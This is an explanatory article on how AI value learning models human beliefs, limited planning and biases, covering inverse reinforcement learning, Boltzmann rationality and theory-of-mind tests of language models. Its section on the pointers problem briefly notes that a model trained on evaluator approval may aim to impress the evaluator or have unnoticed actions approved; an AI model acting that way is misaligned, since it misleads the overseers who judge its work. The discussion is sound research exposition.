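# Modelling what people know and how they reason so that an AI can learn what they value

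## Why an AI that learns values needs a model of the person

In value learning, researchers try to get an AI to infer what people value from evidence such as their choices, statements and ratings. They turned to this approach because nobody can write human values down in full, just as nobody can write down the rule they use to recognise a cat in a photograph. But people act on false beliefs, plan badly and do things they later regret, so what they do doesn't always show what they value. To infer values from behaviour, an AI therefore needs a human model, which is a set of assumptions about how values, beliefs and reasoning together produce behaviour.

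Suppose a person buys lottery tickets and drives without a seatbelt. A $2 ticket for either of the two big American multi-state games returns roughly 60 to 66 cents on average, and the odds of winning the jackpot are about 1 in 300 million (Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues, *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, 2021). A seatbelt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front of a car by 45%, according to an official estimate reported by the US National Safety Council. In 2025, 91.3% of American adults in front seats wore one, according to an observation survey by NHTSA, the American road-safety agency (*Seat Belt Use in 2025*, 2026).

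Suppose first that the AI assumes the person is perfectly rational, so that they know the odds, have weighed everything up and have picked the best option available. The AI would conclude that the ticket is worth more than $2 to them for its own sake, and that driving without a seatbelt has some benefit that outweighs the added risk of death. To serve this person, it would protect both choices. On a larger scale, the same reasoning leads to the stranger conclusion that people who fail to take the best available steps against a catastrophe don't much mind if it happens.

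Suppose instead that the AI allows for any error at all. The person may love gambling, or may loathe it and buy a ticket by mistake every week. The receipts fit both explanations, so the AI can't tell which is true. A usable model of the person has to permit some errors and rule out others. Each kind of error the designer permits makes the model more realistic but leaves the person's values less certain.

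### From behaviour back to a reward function

In the technical literature, a policy is a rule for what someone does in each situation, such as buying a ticket when at the petrol station on a Friday, or leaving the seat belt off when getting into the car. A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function behind it.

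According to the history in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), the problem of recovering an objective from optimal behaviour began in control engineering, where Kalman posed it in 1964. Ng and Russell brought it into AI in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and also assumed optimal behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) always needs some assumption about how objectives lead to behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes IRL in general as inverting a behavioural model, which is a formula that leads from a reward function to a policy. The designer picks the model, and the algorithm runs it backwards, from policy to reward.

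Strict optimality is a brittle formula to run backwards. If someone picks option A over option B eight times and B over A twice, a model in which people always take the better option has only one way to explain the record, which is that A and B are worth exactly the same. So the field soon moved to a model that tolerates slips. Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that people choose better options more often, with random errors that grow rarer as the loss grows:

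P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Here P(a) is the probability that the person picks action a, and β (beta) sets how reliably they pick the best option. When β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows towards infinity the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1.

The formula gives a more sensible answer for the same ten choices. The odds of choosing A over B equal exp(β × the difference in value), and the observed odds are 8 to 2, or 4, so β times the difference equals ln 4, about 1.39. With β = 1, the AI infers that A is worth 1.39 more than B. The unit means nothing outside the model, and with β = 2 the same choices would give 0.69. Ten choices are a small sample, so a careful system would keep several hypotheses open. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) does this by putting the formula inside Bayes' rule. The AI starts with a probability for each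 candidate reward function and raises or lowers it according to how well that candidate explains each choice. In the example, "A is worth 1.39 more" makes the record 4,096 times more likely than "B is worth 1.39 more" does.

When choices unfold over time, the value in the formula is the total reward from taking an action now and behaving perfectly afterwards, with later rewards discounted, rather than the immediate reward. This makes the strong assumption that a person works out the long-run value of every action without error, then makes random mistakes when choosing one.

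The formula is now used to interpret much more than observed actions. Jeon and colleagues show that it fits many other signals once the AI specifies what the person could have done instead. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so their choice reveals that they preferred it to stop. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find the same assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots in which people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons. An error in the formula therefore affects much of current practice.

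### When the choices come from a habit

Now suppose A is a large bag of crisps, B is a small one, and the eight choices come from a habit the person regrets. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) describes a similar thought experiment, in which a "smart pantry" restocks a kitchen based on what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos, so he compromises by keeping a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects only that Doritos disappear quickly, so it orders large bags, then more of them, and the owner ends up eating far more than he wants to.

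Using the formula, the AI has inferred a difference of +1.39, but the true difference is negative. It will offer more of A and count each bag eaten as further evidence. Collecting more data makes this worse. If the person picks A in 80 of 100 choices, the evidence for +1.39 over −1.39 rises from a factor of 4,096 to about 10^36. Many choices average out random slips in both directions, but not a habit that always pulls towards A, and the Boltzmann formula has no term for such a habit.

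A designer can add a term for habit, which adds a fixed amount, h, to the log-odds of choosing A. With β = 1, the observed log-odds of 1.39 then equal the difference in value plus h. If h is 0, A is better by 1.39, but if h is 2, B is better by 0.61. Every value of h fits the ten choices equally well, and observing ten thousand choices wouldn't show which value is right. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that this problem is general.

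A system like the pantry already exists. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe an audit of Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. For white users in the United States, Feed systematically ranked posts by Black friends lower, and vice versa. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. Yet in a survey, users valued both groups' posts about equally. The audit found no such pattern in the tool that suggests new friends, where people deliberate more, and in a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. This suggests that snap reactions are the source, though it doesn't show how much of the gap they explain.

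### Noise, ignorance, limited reasoning and bias

A regretted habit is one of several ways people choose badly, and each calls for a different correction. The driver without a seatbelt may usually buckle up and have forgotten this once. That lapse is random noise, which will average out over a few weeks of observation.

A man who drives without a seat belt may be ignorant of the facts. If he believes that belts do more harm than good in a crash, leaving his off is sensible, and his behaviour is poor evidence of how much he values his life until the AI knows what he believes. Or his reasoning may be limited. He may know the figures but never have worked out that the risk is tiny on any one trip but not over forty years of driving, a calculation few people make as they set off. He may also have a systematic bias, an error that recurs in the same direction. In that case he has done the calculation,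 but every morning he still lets a small discomfort now outweigh a large harm later. Watching him for another year won't correct for this bias, because his behaviour will keep showing the same error.

He may also hate the belt enough to knowingly accept the risk, in which case he has made no mistake.

The Boltzmann formula accounts for little besides noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list well-documented human tendencies that it omits, including loss aversion and misjudging very high and very low probabilities. In practice the categories also overlap, because a person who lacks the time to reason properly will use a shortcut, and a shortcut tends to go wrong in the same way each time.

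The study of such shortcuts goes back to Herbert Simon, an American social scientist. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Simon (1953) proposed a model of choice for organisms with limited computational ability. In the version he published in 1955, he contrasted this with the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his circumstances thoroughly, has stable preferences and can calculate which course of action serves them best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity, and he wanted a theory of rational behavior that fitted the information and computing power people have. In his 1957 book *Models of Man*, he named this bounded rationality, meaning reasoning within limits of time, memory, attention and information.

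One of Simon's examples is a man selling a house. The man considers $15,000 acceptable, and since offers arrive one at a time, he takes the first that is at least that high. Simon also tried a similar procedure on chess. Sixteen moves from the middle of a game allow about 10^24 legal variations, but by looking only for lines that led to clearly won positions, he could cut the search to fewer than 100.

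Suppose the man selling his house accepts $16,000 on Monday, when an offer of $25,000 was due on Tuesday. An AI that assumed he was perfectly informed and always chose what he valued most would infer that selling a day early was worth at least $9,000 to him. If the AI knew how he was choosing, it would infer only that $16,000 was good enough, which is a much weaker claim and probably the correct one.

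Boltzmann rationality can account for some of this. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person settles, on average, for an outcome within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a lower β. The derivation covers how far people fall short, but not in which direction.

### Predicting a person and interpreting one

The smart pantry's forecasts of what its owner would eat were good, but it wrongly treated them as findings about what he wanted. This distinction matters for every kind of model of a person.

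A model that predicts behaviour takes a situation and gives the probability of each action. A model that interprets behaviour also explains it, and attributes part of it to what the person values and the rest to their beliefs and ways of reasoning. In IRL, the planner is the part that turns a reward function into a policy, errors included. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) similarly distinguishes forward models, which predict actions from known preferences, from inverse models, which infer needs and desires from actions.

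Two models can make the same predictions about a person's choices but imply opposite things about what the person wants. In the crisps example, the model with no habit and the model with a pull of 2 both predict that the person will take the large bag 80% of the time. A pantry using the first model would order large bags, while one using the second would stop ordering them. New data from the same kitchen could never favour either model, because their predictions are identical.

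Prediction still matters, because a model that predicts behaviour badly cannot be trusted to interpret it. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that in reward learning, if a human model cannot explain behaviour even when the researcher already knows the reward, then using the model to infer the reward from behaviour will not recover the right one. Good prediction is only a minimum requirement, but machine-learning researchers often judge models by it alone and leave the harder task of interpretation unexamined.

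Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare interpreting behaviour to sonar. A submarine crew receives only the return times of sound waves and needs physics (how temperature, pressure and salinity change the speed of sound) to turn them into distances. Interpreting behaviour requires psychology in the same way. For example, developers train diagnostic software on radiologists' past readings, although errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start, and the training data typically omit how long the radiologist had been working. Recording the hours would improve prediction, but the improved model could then imitate a tired radiologist more faithfully. Someone has to add the assumption that the rested radiologist's reading reflects expertise and the tired one's reflects a mistake. That assumption is uncontroversial for X-rays. But there is no independent measurement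 against which to check an inference about a person's values, and some philosophers and researchers doubt that a person has a single set of values to find.

The lottery study illustrates both jobs well because Lockwood and colleagues did them separately. They first used sales data, and found that a $1 rise in the jackpot's expected value increases ticket sales over three times as much as a $1 fall in the ticket price. They estimate that buyers give the jackpot 230 times the weight that its real probability warrants. These results describe behaviour and help to forecast it. But the factor of 230 could come from bad arithmetic or from the pleasure of dreaming about a win, and the sales figures fit either explanation.

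To separate the two, the economists surveyed a nationally representative panel about self-control, financial literacy, statistical reasoning and beliefs about lottery returns, and also about how much people enjoy playing. They predict that Americans would spend 43% less on lotteries if they had perfect self-control, correct beliefs and the skills of the survey's best scorers. They caution that this is a statistical association and may not be the causal effect of bias. Some mistakes may also reduce spending. The average person underestimates how much of the money goes back to winners, so correcting that belief might sell more tickets.

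Even this careful division depends on the economists' own decision to count innumeracy as a mistake and enjoyment as a legitimate preference. Most people would probably agree with that decision, but someone who thought that daydreaming about a jackpot was itself an error could arrive at a figure well above 43% from the same survey answers.

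## Inferring what a person believes along with what they want

The economists who studied lotteries could ask people what they believed about the odds. An AI that only watches behaviour has to infer people's beliefs from the same actions it uses to infer their values. It therefore needs a belief model, an account of what a person believes, correctly or not.

Suppose a person eats at a cafe although the noodle shop next door is open. They may prefer the cafe, or they may prefer noodles and think the shop closes on Mondays. To weigh these explanations, the AI first lists every combination of taste and belief and gives each a prior probability, meaning its probability before the AI has seen anything. For each combination, it then works out how likely such a person would be to eat at the cafe. Finally it applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the two numbers and rescales the results so that they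 add up to 1:

P(taste, belief | action) ∝ P(action | taste, belief) × P(taste, belief)

Suppose a person values their favourite place at 3 and the other at 1, but values either at 0 if they believe it is closed. Before they choose, the two tastes are equally likely, and there is a 50% chance that they think the noodle shop is closed. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, someone who prefers the cafe and knows the noodle shop is open picks the cafe with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88. Someone who prefers noodles but thinks the shop is closed picks the cafe with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or 0.73.

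| Favourite | Belief about the noodle shop | Chance of eating at the cafe | Probability once the AI has seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cafe | Open | 0.88 | 0.328 |
| Cafe | Closed | 0.95 | 0.355 |
| Noodles | Open | 0.12 | 0.044 |
| Noodles | Closed | 0.73 | 0.272 |

The first two rows add up to a probability of 0.68 that the person prefers the cafe. If the AI had assumed that they knew the noodle shop was open, the probability would have been 0.88. If it had assumed that they thought the shop was closed, the probability would have been 0.57, because a choice with only one real option is weak evidence of taste. It is still some evidence because, in this model, even someone who thinks a shop is closed occasionally tries the door, and does so more often if they don't much like the cafe. The AI has also learned something about the person's beliefs, since the probability that they think the shop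 is closed has risen from 0.5 to 0.63.

The next day a friend tells the person that the noodle shop is open, and the person goes there. The probability that they prefer the cafe drops to 0.23, and the probability that they had thought the shop was closed on the first day rises to 0.78. An AI that assumed they had known all along that the shop was open would count one choice for each place, and its probability that they prefer the cafe would return to 0.5.

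The mistake in this example is about the state of the world, and a single fact corrects it. People can also be wrong about how their actions affect the world, or describe the world in concepts that the AI doesn't share. These cases need different methods.

### Beliefs about the state of the world

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to explain what others do by what they believe and want. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) tested whether the conclusions people draw from watching someone match the results of a calculation like the one above.

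Their participants watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, which has only two parking spaces for them. In one animation the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck. He walks past it and round a building, finds the Lebanese truck on the other side, then turns back and eats at the Korean one. Participants concluded that he had wanted the Mexican truck most and had expected to find it behind the building, although that truck never appears on screen.

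The model reaches the same conclusion by elimination. It assumes that each step takes the student a little effort, that he sees whatever is in his line of sight, and that he updates his beliefs sensibly when he sees something new. He would have stopped at the Korean truck if he had liked it best, and he wouldn't have turned back if he had been hoping for the Lebanese one. The model considers seven possible values for each of the three trucks, which gives 343 reward functions before counting possible beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a related model that starts with a weight for every pairing of a goal with a starting state of the world. After each action, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that action under that pairing. The number of pairings grows quickly as the situation becomes more complicated.

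Sixteen people from an MIT subject pool rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at the start. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. Baker and colleagues also tried a version in which the student always knows where every truck is, which is the usual assumption in IRL. That version was worse at inferring desires as well as beliefs, with correlations of 0.67 for desires and 0.11 for beliefs.

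*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reported a fuller analysis of what appears to be the same set of ratings. It also added a stronger competing model, a simple rule that uses only the direction the student is moving and does not represent mental states. The rule predicted people's judgements about beliefs about as well as the full model did (0.77 against 0.78), but did much worse on desires (0.62 against 0.91).

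In a second experiment, 176 people online knew which of three food carts the walker preferred but could not see where the carts were, and had to work out the locations from his route. The full model correlated with their answers at 0.91, the all-knowing version at 0.63 and the movement rule at 0.61. An AI could use the same inference to learn about the world from a person whose wants it already understands.

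These correlations are impressive, but they measure agreement with other observers. The student is a triangle on a screen, so he has no real desires to check the answers against. Baker and colleagues also left five of the 78 scenarios out of the 2017 analysis because no combination of belief and desire made the student's route rational. Those scenarios produced most of the largest errors in the 2011 analysis. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may credit others with more rationality than they have, in which case a model could match human judgement closely and share its mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had already extended this kind of inference in 2016 to people who also plan badly.

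### Beliefs about how the world responds

A driver may know where the kerb is and still skid into it because he expects the car to grip an icy road as it grips a dry one. His steering would be sensible on a dry road. An AI that assumed he understood how the car handles on ice might conclude that he wanted to hit the kerb.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a method for this case. In IRL, the value of an action depends on what happens next:

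Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the next situation, R the reward, V the value of continuing from s′, and γ the discount on later rewards. T gives the probability of each possible next situation. Most methods use the true probabilities for T. Reddy and colleagues instead used the probabilities the person expects, which they estimated by searching for the T that made the observed actions most probable under the Boltzmann formula.

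The method first learns the person's expectations from tasks where their goal is already known. It then holds those expectations fixed and uses them to infer what the person wants in new tasks. The first stage needs several tasks, because with only one, the method can explain any behaviour by assuming that the person expects every button to take them straight to the target.

In one simulation, a user moved around a grid of 49 squares with scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Ordinary IRL assumed the user knew what the buttons did, and failed to learn where the user wanted to go. It succeeded when Reddy and colleagues gave it the user's mistaken beliefs about the buttons. They also tried learning the rewards and the beliefs at the same time, using a variant of an existing algorithm. That did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Their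 own algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but they found that this usually made the user's beliefs too hard to learn correctly.

They then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. Without help, the players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm compared 100 random settings of the game's physics and found that the players' actions would have made more sense in a slower game. The software used this finding to work out where a player expected each button press to take the craft, then chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players landed far more often and crashed far less. Their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7, while agreement with "my actions were carried out" did not change significantly.

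It is less clear that the players had false beliefs. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably be useful to anyone with ordinary reflexes. A player who understood the physics perfectly but couldn't keep up might press the same buttons. Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest that people who know the real physics may plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The reason for the players' mistakes hardly matters if the aim is to land the craft, but it would matter to a tutor deciding whether to explain gravity or slow the game down.

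### Concepts that the AI does not share

Suppose the person at the noodle shop buys a second bowl and leaves it at a shrine so that her grandmother's spirit won't go hungry. An AI whose model of the world contains no spirits can represent the noodles, the shrine and the woman's belief. But she wants her grandmother to have eaten, not just to believe it, and nothing in the AI's model corresponds to that.

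*The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 essay by AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes a difficulty that arises when a person and an AI have different ontologies, the sets of concepts in which they describe the world. People value things like trees, friends and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. These are latent variables in a person's model of the world, meaning quantities in the model that the person doesn't observe directly. An AI can't use a reward function over those variables until it knows which parts of its own model, if any, they correspond to. If a person values the happiness of ghosts, for example, the AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to it. Wentworth calls finding this correspondence, and saying what would make it correct, the pointers problem.

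It is tempting to avoid the problem by going with whatever the person thinks is happening. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world as highly as the others. If they show news reports of mass graves, the person ranks it low, and the AI may learn that people prefer their genocides to stay out of the news. (Something similar happens when an evaluator approves an AI's work without realising what the AI did.)

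The person could rank the AI's possible actions instead of the resulting worlds, but then they would have to foresee the consequences of each action. Some actions might not fit into their concepts at all. Wentworth gives the example of a premodern thinker faced with genetic engineering. Relying on the AI's better model doesn't solve this, because that model may not contain the things the person cares about.

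Another problem is that even a perfect reasoner's choices may not reveal everything they value. People can care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect. They would make the same choices whether or not they cared, so no record of those choices can show how much the strangers matter to them.

How serious this problem is depends on how often translation fails. Wentworth accepts that a concept such as "tree" picks out a real pattern, which an alien or a very different AI could also find because it helps with prediction. Language models have the further advantage of learning from a huge amount of text in which people use these concepts. A good one can explain what the woman means by her grandmother's spirit and probably what the offering means to her. But a model can understand a concept without acting on it. If training rewards whatever an evaluator approves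 of, the model may still aim to make a good impression on the evaluator. Translating the woman's concepts also doesn't show how she would want to handle discovering that spirits don't exist. She might keep leaving the noodles as a sign of respect, or she might feel foolish and stop. An AI would need to know what she would want in that case to help her well.

### Do current AI systems keep track of what a user knows?

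An AI can't allow for a person's false belief unless it notices it. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford tested 24 language models on KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief across 13 tasks (Stanford, 2025). The most recent models were over 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*.

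Language models did much worse when a user introduced a false statement with "I believe that". *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%.

Part of that drop may come from a tendency to correct false beliefs. A model that responds to a false belief with the right answer may still have recognized that the person holds that belief. Both models are also old (GPT-4o dates from 2024 and R1 from January 2025), so their scores are a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

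Work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, suggests that larger models are better at tracking what others know. Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026). *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that the larger models were more sensitive to what a character in a story could know, and it found a similar pattern with scale. Earlier studies had found that small changes to a story's wording could make a previously successful model fail.

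High scores can also mislead. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) points out that a correct final answer doesn't show whether a model reasoned about beliefs or just tracked who moved what. Some standard tests are now so easy that they no longer distinguish models, although at least three still show substantial gaps between models.

A more demanding test varies beliefs and desires independently, as in the cafe table. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) does this with a character called Jason, who is about to open a container. It combines nine possible beliefs, three desires and nine states of the world, giving 243 cases, and records the probability GPT-4o assigns to Jason opening each container. The middle step of Bayes' rule uses these probabilities, so if they are wrong, an inference about Jason's desires will be wrong too, even if the rest of the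 calculation is correct. The title states the paper's conclusion, though GPT-4o is again an old model.

Real users also learn as they talk. The test set DToM-Track, from *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026), contains generated conversations in which a speaker changes their mind at a planned point, with questions about what that speaker believed before a given turn. This matters for value learning because a person's choice has to be interpreted using what they believed when they made it.

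*KnowSim* (2026) tests assistants on simulated users who are unaware of some concepts, struggle with others and know the rest well. A good explanation moves a concept up one of these levels, provided the user understands its prerequisites well enough. Simulation lets researchers know exactly what the user knows, but unlike real learners, these users never forget anything during a session.

The evidence from real people is more limited. In *Touching or Chatting* (2026), blind and low-vision people used a language model to learn about unfamiliar types of chart. They wanted it to take more account of what they already knew, and one suggested that it check whether he understood the first idea before moving to the next.

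### When an odd belief and an odd desire fit equally well

Joint inference works best when different explanations predict different actions, but sometimes they predict the same one. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum give the example of Harold, who walks across campus to the library and finds it locked. He may have wanted a book and thought the library was open, or he may have been almost certain it was closed but needed the book so badly that he went anyway. The second explanation is more plausible at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he has probably come to use the drop box.

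Harold's surroundings help the AI tell his beliefs from his desires, but surroundings don't help with the man who drives without a seatbelt. He may have an odd belief (that belts do more harm than good) or an odd desire (to be free of the strap whatever the risk). Suppose the AI initially assumes that the belief is twice as common as the desire, and that either would lead him to leave the belt off on 95% of trips. The odds stay at two to one in favour of the belief whether the AI sees him make one trip without a belt or a thousand. The AI becomes more confident that he is an unusual driver, but its estimate of which kind still comes entirely from its initial assumption.

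Yet the two explanations call for different help. A man who is wrong about seat belt safety needs the figures, but one who hates the strap may already know them and would be better off with a more comfortable belt.

To tell the two explanations apart, the AI needs a situation in which they would lead him to act differently. Suppose he buckles in his young daughter before setting off. Someone who thought belts were dangerous might do that on, say, 5% of trips, while someone who merely hated wearing one would do it on 95%. If the AI had put the odds at two to one that he thought belts were dangerous, this single observation would change them to more than nine to one against.

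This works for the same reason as Reddy and colleagues' method. The AI treats the man's goal in one task as known (he wants his daughter to survive a crash), uses it to learn what he believes, and then applies that belief to a task where his goal is uncertain. If he buckles her in only to avoid a fine, the AI can no longer use the observation to tell the two explanations apart. An AI that didn't already know how he felt about his daughter would also learn much less from watching him fasten her belt.

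## Modelling limited planning and systematic bias

People can know all the relevant facts and still choose badly. A daily smoker may know exactly what cigarettes do to her, regret each one and wish she could quit. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) used a similar case to argue that an AI should model the particular ways planning goes wrong, instead of treating every lapse as random noise. They modelled one such failing in detail, where people make a plan and then abandon it when the time comes to act.

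### Why plans change as the moment approaches

Someone might choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Hyperbolic discounting accounts for both choices by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. The immediate $100 keeps its full value, while $110 tomorrow is valued at 110/2, or $55. For the later pair, the $110 is valued at 110/32, or $3.44, and the $100 at 100/31, or $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110. But on day 30 the $100 is available immediately, so the person takes it instead.

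Discounting at a constant rate would never produce this reversal. If someone halved the value of a reward for each day of delay, the $110 would always be worth 55% as much to them as the $100, whether the choice was a minute or a month away.

People who discount hyperbolically may or may not see the change coming. Following earlier work in economics, Evans and colleagues call a planner Naive if she expects to go on weighing her options as she does now, and Sophisticated if she correctly predicts that she will weigh them differently later. Both planners use the Boltzmann formula, with later rewards discounted:

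P(a) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, d, a))

EU(s, d, a) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, d + 1, a′)]

EU is the expected utility of taking action a in situation s, as it looks from d steps beforehand. U is the immediate reward, k sets how steeply the person discounts, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The planners differ only in how they predict a′. The Naive planner assumes that she will choose it with a delay of d + 1, as if she were still looking at it from a distance, while the Sophisticated planner assumes a delay of 0. Both planners act with a delay of 0, so only the Sophisticated planner predicts her own behaviour correctly.

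Evans and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who is Naive, and Beth, who is Sophisticated. Both are walking to lunch in a neighbourhood with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. Suppose, for illustration, that a donut is worth 10 to each of them, a meal at the cafe is worth 24, k = 1, and neither makes random slips.

| Option, seen from the start | Steps away | Discounted value |
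|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 3 | 2.50 |
| Donut shop on the short road to the cafe | 4 | 2.00 |
| Cafe by the short road | 6 | 3.43 |
| Cafe by the long road | 8 | 2.67 |

Alice takes the short road to the cafe because that plan has the highest value. She expects to walk past the donut shop on the way, because from the start of the walk she values its donuts at only 2.00. But when she gets to the door, she values a donut at 10 and the cafe, two steps further on, at 24/3, or 8, so she goes in. Her route was poor whichever food she preferred, since she could have bought a donut closer to where she started.

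Beth has the same tastes but knows what she would do at that door. She expects the short road to lead to a donut worth 2.00, so she takes the long road to the cafe, which is worth 2.67. If the long road were closed, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop. She would walk past the one on the short road only if the meal at the cafe were worth more than 30.

An AI can use this model and Bayes' rule to infer from a person's choices how likely each combination of tastes, beliefs, type of planner, steepness of discounting and amount of noise is. If the AI already knew that Alice was Naive, that k was 1 and that a donut was worth 10 to her, it could infer from her walk that the cafe was worth between 17.5 and 30. At less than 17.5 she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and at more than 30 she would have kept walking to the cafe. An AI that assumed sensible planning with random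 errors would count her lunch as evidence that she prefers donuts.

Evans and colleagues define a person's preferences as the utilities before discounting. They therefore count what Alice wants at the start of the walk as her preference and treat her change of mind at the door as a lapse. But someone who thought Alice only found out what she wanted when she smelled the donuts could use the same equations.

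### How human observers explain the same walks

To test the model, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret walks like Alice's and Beth's. In the first experiment, 120 people were split into two groups, and each group judged one of the walks. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had seen two earlier walks that suggested the walker preferred the cafe. They rated four explanations on a scale of 1 to 3. They gave the highest rating to giving in to temptation for Alice's walk and to avoiding temptation for Beth's, above alternatives such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

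In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's, with no information about the walker's tastes or knowledge. They favoured explanations based on false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation. For example, they suggested that Alice hadn't known the nearer donut shop was open, or that Beth had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. The model's three most plausible explanations for each walk matched theirs. Temptation also scored lower in the model, because it explains these routes only if the person's tastes fall within a narrow range.

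In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same walker eat at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, after a detour like Beth's. When asked, 54% said the walker preferred the cafe. The model gave this preference a probability of 0.59. A version without time inconsistency favoured the donut shop and could account for the detour only as noise.

This agreement tells us little about whether the model's 0.59 is right. Of the 50 people, 27 (54%) said the walker preferred the cafe, which is about what coin flips would give. The model's figure is also a degree of confidence, not a share of people. If all 50 had been 59% confident that the walker preferred the cafe, and had answered accordingly, every one of them would have said the cafe. The result does count against the simple rule that people value most what they choose most often, since anyone following that rule would have picked the donut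 shop.

There is also no way to check who was right, because the walkers were imaginary, like Baker and colleagues' hungry student. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for later work. They argue that people have expertise in interpreting simple, familiar situations, which is reasonable for choices such as where to eat lunch but less reassuring for decisions that few people have ever had to make.

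### Changing one part of the planning equation at a time

Time inconsistency is one bias among dozens. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, devised a way to compare several of them, starting from the Bellman equation, which describes perfect planning:

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing, averaged over what might happen next, as in the equation that Reddy and colleagues adapted. The planner picks the action with the highest value. Because the value of each state depends on the values of the states that may follow, the planner starts with a guess and recalculates until the values stop changing. Each recalculation is called a Bellman update. Chan and colleagues produced biased planners by changing one part of this update at a time.

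| Part of the update | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best action (max) | Pick better actions more often, but not always | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities (T) | Raise the probability of good outcomes | Optimism |
| Probabilities (T) | Treat the likeliest outcome as nearly certain | Illusion of control |
| Rewards (R) | Shrink large amounts and give losses extra weight | Loss aversion |
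| Adding up rewards over time | Give more weight to the single best moment | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
| Discount (γ) or number of updates | Discount more steeply, or stop after a few steps | Short-sightedness |

Each change has a parameter that sets its strength. For instance, the optimistic planner multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × the outcome's value), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two outcomes worth 1 and 0 are equally likely, a planner with ω = 1 believes she has a 73% chance of the better one.

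Chan and colleagues used simulated people, whose true reward functions they knew. In one set of tests, they generated 20 small random worlds, with 64 possible reward functions. The AI watched up to 30 actions and then assigned a probability to each reward function. Its score depended on the probability it assigned to the true one.

When the AI wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had kept its prior probabilities. In a grid world with two rewards, one simulated person planned only four steps ahead and headed for the nearer reward because the other was too far away for her to consider. An AI that assumed she had considered both would conclude that the nearer one must be almost as good. The penalty for such a mistake grows with the AI's confidence. The penalty is 4.2 points if the AI spreads its belief evenly over 64 reward functions, but 13.8 if it gives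 the true one a probability of one in a million.

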